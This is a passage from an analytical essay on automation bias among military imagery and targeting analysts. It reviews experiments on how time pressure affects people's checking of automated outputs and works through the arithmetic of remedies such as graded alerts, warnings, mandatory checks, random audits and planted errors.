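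An organisation can also use the saving to reduce staff. Whitworth said that an Army team of 20 using Maven had matched or outperformed a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. In a team of 20, each member would have 72 seconds per decision, even if they did nothing else. If two people had to examine each target, each would have 36 seconds.

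Analysts spend some of their time training the software. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI might one day do the work of many people, but that many people first have to label images to train it. The experienced analysts who are best at labeling are also best able to catch the software's errors.

According to Whitworth, an automated system at the Maritime Safety Office cut processing time by about 65 per cent and data entry errors by 35 per cent. The drop in errors is a real benefit, but people may have made fewer typing mistakes simply because they typed less. The figures don't show that they spent the saved time checking the system's outputs.

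Nearly all of this evidence comes from officials speaking at conferences, where a record number of maps makes a better story than an extra hour spent checking each target. They would probably not mention additional checking even if it had happened. But demand gives managers a strong reason to choose more output over more checking, and they can count the requests they have met far more easily than the errors they have prevented. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that requests for NGA's support had risen sharply over the previous year, and Baker called the demands on the intelligence community "insatiable".

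When a machine saves enough time, analysts can have time to check its output even as the volume grows. By Whitworth's account, a map that used to take about two months now takes 20 minutes. An hour's review would bring that to 80 minutes. Reviewing all 7,500 maps this way would have taken 25 people the same seven and a half weeks. Whitworth called the maps safe and usable but did not say how long anyone had spent checking them.

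## What keeps people checking when time is short?

Time for review helps only if analysts use it to check, and on the busiest days they may have little of it. Researchers have therefore tried to help people check better in the time they have, such as by showing them the software's reasoning, grading its alerts, letting them see it fail or warning them about errors. But many of the experiments gave people plenty of time. A remedy that worked in those experiments may fail under time pressure, because reading an explanation or acting on a warning also takes time.

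### Showing the software's reasoning

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested transparency as a remedy under two time limits. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to use for each mission. With 12 seconds, they were worse at telling when to follow the advice and reported a higher workload.

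A more detailed display of the software's reasoning made people more accurate, but it did not reduce the accuracy they lost under the shorter time limit. To use invented figures, if the shorter limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent with the basic display, it might lower it from 86 to 78 per cent with the detailed one, a loss of eight points in both cases.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that the display also did less to help people reject wrong advice than to help them accept correct advice. In a further experiment in that paper, 131 students had up to 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. Bar charts showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so a student could find the error by comparing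 the chart with the map. With the charts, students accepted more of the correct advice and decided faster, but they rejected no more of the wrong advice.

In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, an explanation reduced overreliance when the mazes were hardest, and a wrong answer there appeared as a line through a wall. A missing symbol is much easier to overlook. An explanation beside each box might therefore help an analyst confirm real vehicles sooner but not keep the shipping container out of the briefing, unless the explanation makes the error obvious at a glance.

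### Grading alerts by how likely they are to be right

An analyst who has time to check only half of a machine's outputs needs to know which ones are most doubtful. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) tested this kind of information under light and heavy workloads. Thirty students did flight tasks on one screen while alarms warned of possible engine trouble. To check an alarm, they had to turn to a second screen and press a key to see the engines' oil temperature and pressure.

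Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, and 18 were true. In one session, all the alarms looked and sounded alike. In the other, the system marked 16 alarms as likely to be true, and 14 of them were. Of the remaining 84, four were true.

The students checked 51 per cent of alarms under the light workload and 40 per cent under the heavy one. They had to open the readings to check an alarm, so this is direct evidence that a heavier workload can make people look at less information. Grading the alarms helped them choose what to check. The published rates imply that they checked about 10 true and 44 false alarms per session when the alarms were all alike, and about 14 true and 22 false ones when the system graded them. The improvement for true alarms was larger under the heavy workload.

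This is the best evidence here for a remedy that works under load, although it comes from only 30 students. Four of the 84 alarms that the system graded as unlikely were true, so a student who skipped that group would still miss them. The students ignored alarms they did not check, whereas an analyst may accept boxes she has not checked, so she should use the grades to find the boxes least likely to be right.

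Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that grading alerts can also reduce checking. Their 60 participants did a quality-control task on containers alongside a second task involving arithmetic. Among those who could check alerts, people with one kind of alert checked 92 per cent of them. People with two kinds checked 92 per cent of the amber warnings but only 37 per cent of the more reliable red alarms. They made about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for people with one kind. The group with two kinds made no more wrong decisions about the containers and got more of the second task done. Everyone had the same two tasks, so the experiment does not show how a heavier workload affects checking. Each check was also quick and gave a definite answer, which is rarely true of checking a dark shape in a satellite image.

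Statements of confidence did not help overall in the 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles. Half the students saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90 per cent) or "somewhat" confident (60 per cent). When it was less confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice. The researchers suggest that such statements may be more useful to people with another task to do. Each mission also had its own time limit, so students could not use time saved on confident advice to consider doubtful advice.

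However, graded alerts do not always help people who have another task. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that aids with more false alarms made people worse at their other tasks, and that graded alerts did not make up for this. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether a related study by Wickens and Colcombe tested the same kind of graded alert, because its alerts indicated the distance between aircraft rather than the chance that an alert was right.

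### Letting people see the software fail

In a life-support simulation by Bahner and colleagues, half the participants trained with an alarm that missed two of ten faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. When the alarm first missed a fault in the later test, 80 per cent of those who had only been told about failures missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced them. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, apparently because the group that had only been told had learned from the first.

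People who had experienced missed alarms also looked at more readings while the system reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. But they did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. Across both groups, people opened on average 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of people followed its one wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at more readings when the system reported no fault. Training for imagery analysts should therefore include both false boxes and vehicles the software missed.

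*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The results of Bahner and colleagues fit this conclusion, since training reduced the errors but almost one person in five still missed the first fault.

It is less clear whether the benefit would hold in a crisis, because everyone in the simulation had the same two small side tasks and the researchers did not vary the deadline or the workload. Training under pressure could have the opposite effect if the software almost never fails. Students in Rice and colleagues' target-detection task learned to follow an accurate aid while hurried, then kept following it when they had more time.

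### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

A written warning is much cheaper than a training course. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles. The researchers recorded how long participants spent on each part of the dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they viewed.

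One group read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. A second group read that European law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A third group read neither message.

People who had read the warning checked more by some measures. For the first job, they opened about 15 of the more detailed profile pages on average, compared with 8 in the group without a message. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on records of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the other group. But those records concerned personality and could not reveal the planted errors. Compared with the group without a message, people who had read the warning did not choose significantly more of the suitable applicants for either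 job, but they rated their decisions more highly.

A warning could therefore make an analyst more confident without helping her catch more errors. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since all groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five. People who opened more profiles also tended to choose better, so the extra checking may have been too little or in the wrong place. A warning might work better if it told people which errors to expect and where to look for them.

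Reminding people of their responsibility made them feel more responsible but did not make them check significantly more. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in an experiment may expect someone to evaluate them anyway, which would weaken the effect of a reminder.

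Participants had ten minutes for each job, but the published average times for the second job add up to only about seven. Most participants therefore probably had time to spare, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a warning helps people who have to stop before finishing their checks.

### Judging the image before seeing the label

Another remedy is to have the analyst judge the image before she sees the software's answer. There is some evidence that this helps under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried puzzle solvers accepted wrong advice less often if they answered first. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage task, time pressure did not measurably harm the performance of people who received advice after their own search.

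However, judging first takes time that a hurried analyst lacks. She has to search the whole image, reach an answer and then compare it with the software's, whereas she could go straight to the box if it were already on the image. If she rushes the search, her own answer becomes less reliable and therefore less useful as a check.

In the earlier example, 40 analysts had 14,400 minutes a day between them for 10,000 detections, enough for 4,800 checks at three minutes each. If an independent judgement takes five minutes, making one for a tenth of the detections takes 5,000 minutes, about 35 per cent of the team's day. The remaining 9,400 minutes are enough for 3,133 ordinary checks, so the team examines 4,133 detections instead of 4,800.

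If the team chooses the tenth at random, it catches fewer errors overall. If 10 per cent of detections are wrong, those 1,000 detections contain about 100 errors, and ordinary checks would find 80 of them. Perfect independent judgements would find the other 20, but the team would give up 667 ordinary checks that would have found about 53.

Independent judgements can be worthwhile for the riskiest detections. Suppose the riskiest 1,000 contain 300 errors, of which ordinary checks would find 240. If only 5 per cent of the detections that the team stops checking to make time are wrong, the team misses about 27 errors that it would otherwise have caught. Independent judgements then have to find more than 267 of the 300 errors to be worth the time. This calculation leaves out vehicles that the software missed but that an analyst may notice when searching the whole image.

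### More staff, fewer outputs or mandatory checks

Hiring more analysts deals with the lack of time directly. By the capacity formula, checking all 10,000 detections at three minutes each takes 500 hours a day, which requires 84 analysts instead of 40 if each has six usable hours. But people don't always use the time they have well. The analysts who investigated the Ariane 5 failure stopped long before their time ran out.

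An organisation can also limit how many outputs each analyst handles. At three minutes per check, the limit would be 120 a day, so 40 analysts could handle 4,800. Managers would then have to decide whether to hold back the other 5,200 or release them labelled as unchecked.

Mandatory checks can reserve time for the outputs that could do the most harm. Suppose 300 of the day's detections could lead to an air strike, and a rule requires two analysts to spend ten minutes each checking every one. These checks take 6,000 minutes, or 42 per cent of the team's day. The remaining time is enough to check 2,800 of the other 9,700 detections. If managers introduce the rule but keep the same deadline for processing everything, analysts will have to cut short either the mandatory checks or the others.

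The rule should also specify what evidence the analyst must examine. Otherwise, confirming only that a target is male, as one officer in Gaza did, would count as a check. Requiring a recent image of every fixed target could have led someone to see the walls and play markings at the school in Minab. A minimum viewing time would be a weaker safeguard because it doesn't ensure that anyone studies the image.

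A law that requires people to review a machine's decisions may not guarantee them time to do it. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them. Kupfer and colleagues argue that the reviewer must actively assess the case, not just passively approve the decision. But the article sets no minimum time for a review, so an employer could give one reviewer a thousand applications a day. In the hiring experiment, participants who read about this law checked no more than those who received no message.

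This is a civilian law, but an order to review military targets, such as the one the Israeli army says its analysts have, could have the same weakness. To make it workable, commanders would have to estimate how long the check takes and either provide enough analyst hours or approve fewer targets.

### Random audits and planted errors

Managers can estimate how many errors get past their analysts by taking a random sample of accepted outputs and having someone examine them without a deadline. If a share e of accepted outputs is wrong and the auditors recognise every error, the probability of finding at least one error in a sample of n is

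1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, auditors who check a sample of 60 have a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one error. The table shows how that chance falls if they recognise only some of the errors.

| Errors the auditors recognise | Chance of finding at least one in 60 outputs | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| 80% | 91% | 74 |
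| 25% | 53% | 239 |

In the earlier examples, a quick look found 25 per cent of errors. Auditors who checked that quickly would find no errors in almost half of their samples, even though one accepted output in twenty was wrong. They need time for better checks and, ideally, evidence the analyst did not have, such as an image from the following week. At ten minutes each, 60 audits take ten hours, about 4 per cent of the team's daily checking time.

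Finding one error shows that some get through, but gives little indication of how many. A sample of 60 accepted outputs would contain three errors on average if 5 per cent were wrong and six if 10 per cent were, but either number could easily vary by a few through chance. Auditors would need to check about 430 outputs from a quiet week and as many from a busy one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5 per cent in the quiet week to 10 per cent in the busy one. At ten minutes per output, each week's sample would take about 72 hours to check.

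Random samples also tend to miss rare but serious errors. If one accepted output in a thousand wrongly identifies a school as a military base, a sample of 60 has only about a 6 per cent chance of including one. Auditors should examine a larger share of the outputs that could lead to a strike, preferably before anyone acts on them. They also need a separate sample of unmarked images, because they can't find the vehicles the software missed by checking only accepted outputs.

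Kupfer and colleagues suggest deliberately programming errors into a system and pointing them out when people overlook them, though they did not test this. Because the organisation knows where the planted errors are, it can measure what share its analysts catch without relying on auditors to recognise them. But a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If analysts catch 15 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent.

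Planted errors could also keep analysts alert by regularly reminding them that the software fails, much as the missed alarms did in training. They also make each check more worthwhile, because any given label is more likely to be wrong. But if 5 per cent of 10,000 labels are already wrong, raising the share to 10 per cent takes about 556 planted errors. Checking them all would use about 12 per cent of the team's day, time that analysts could otherwise spend looking for real errors.

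The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones, or analysts will learn to spot the fakes and the measured catch rate will overstate how many real errors they catch. Before a briefing goes out, the organisation has to remove every planted error that analysts accepted. If analysts catch fewer errors in a rush, more planted ones will need removing when staff have the least time to do it.
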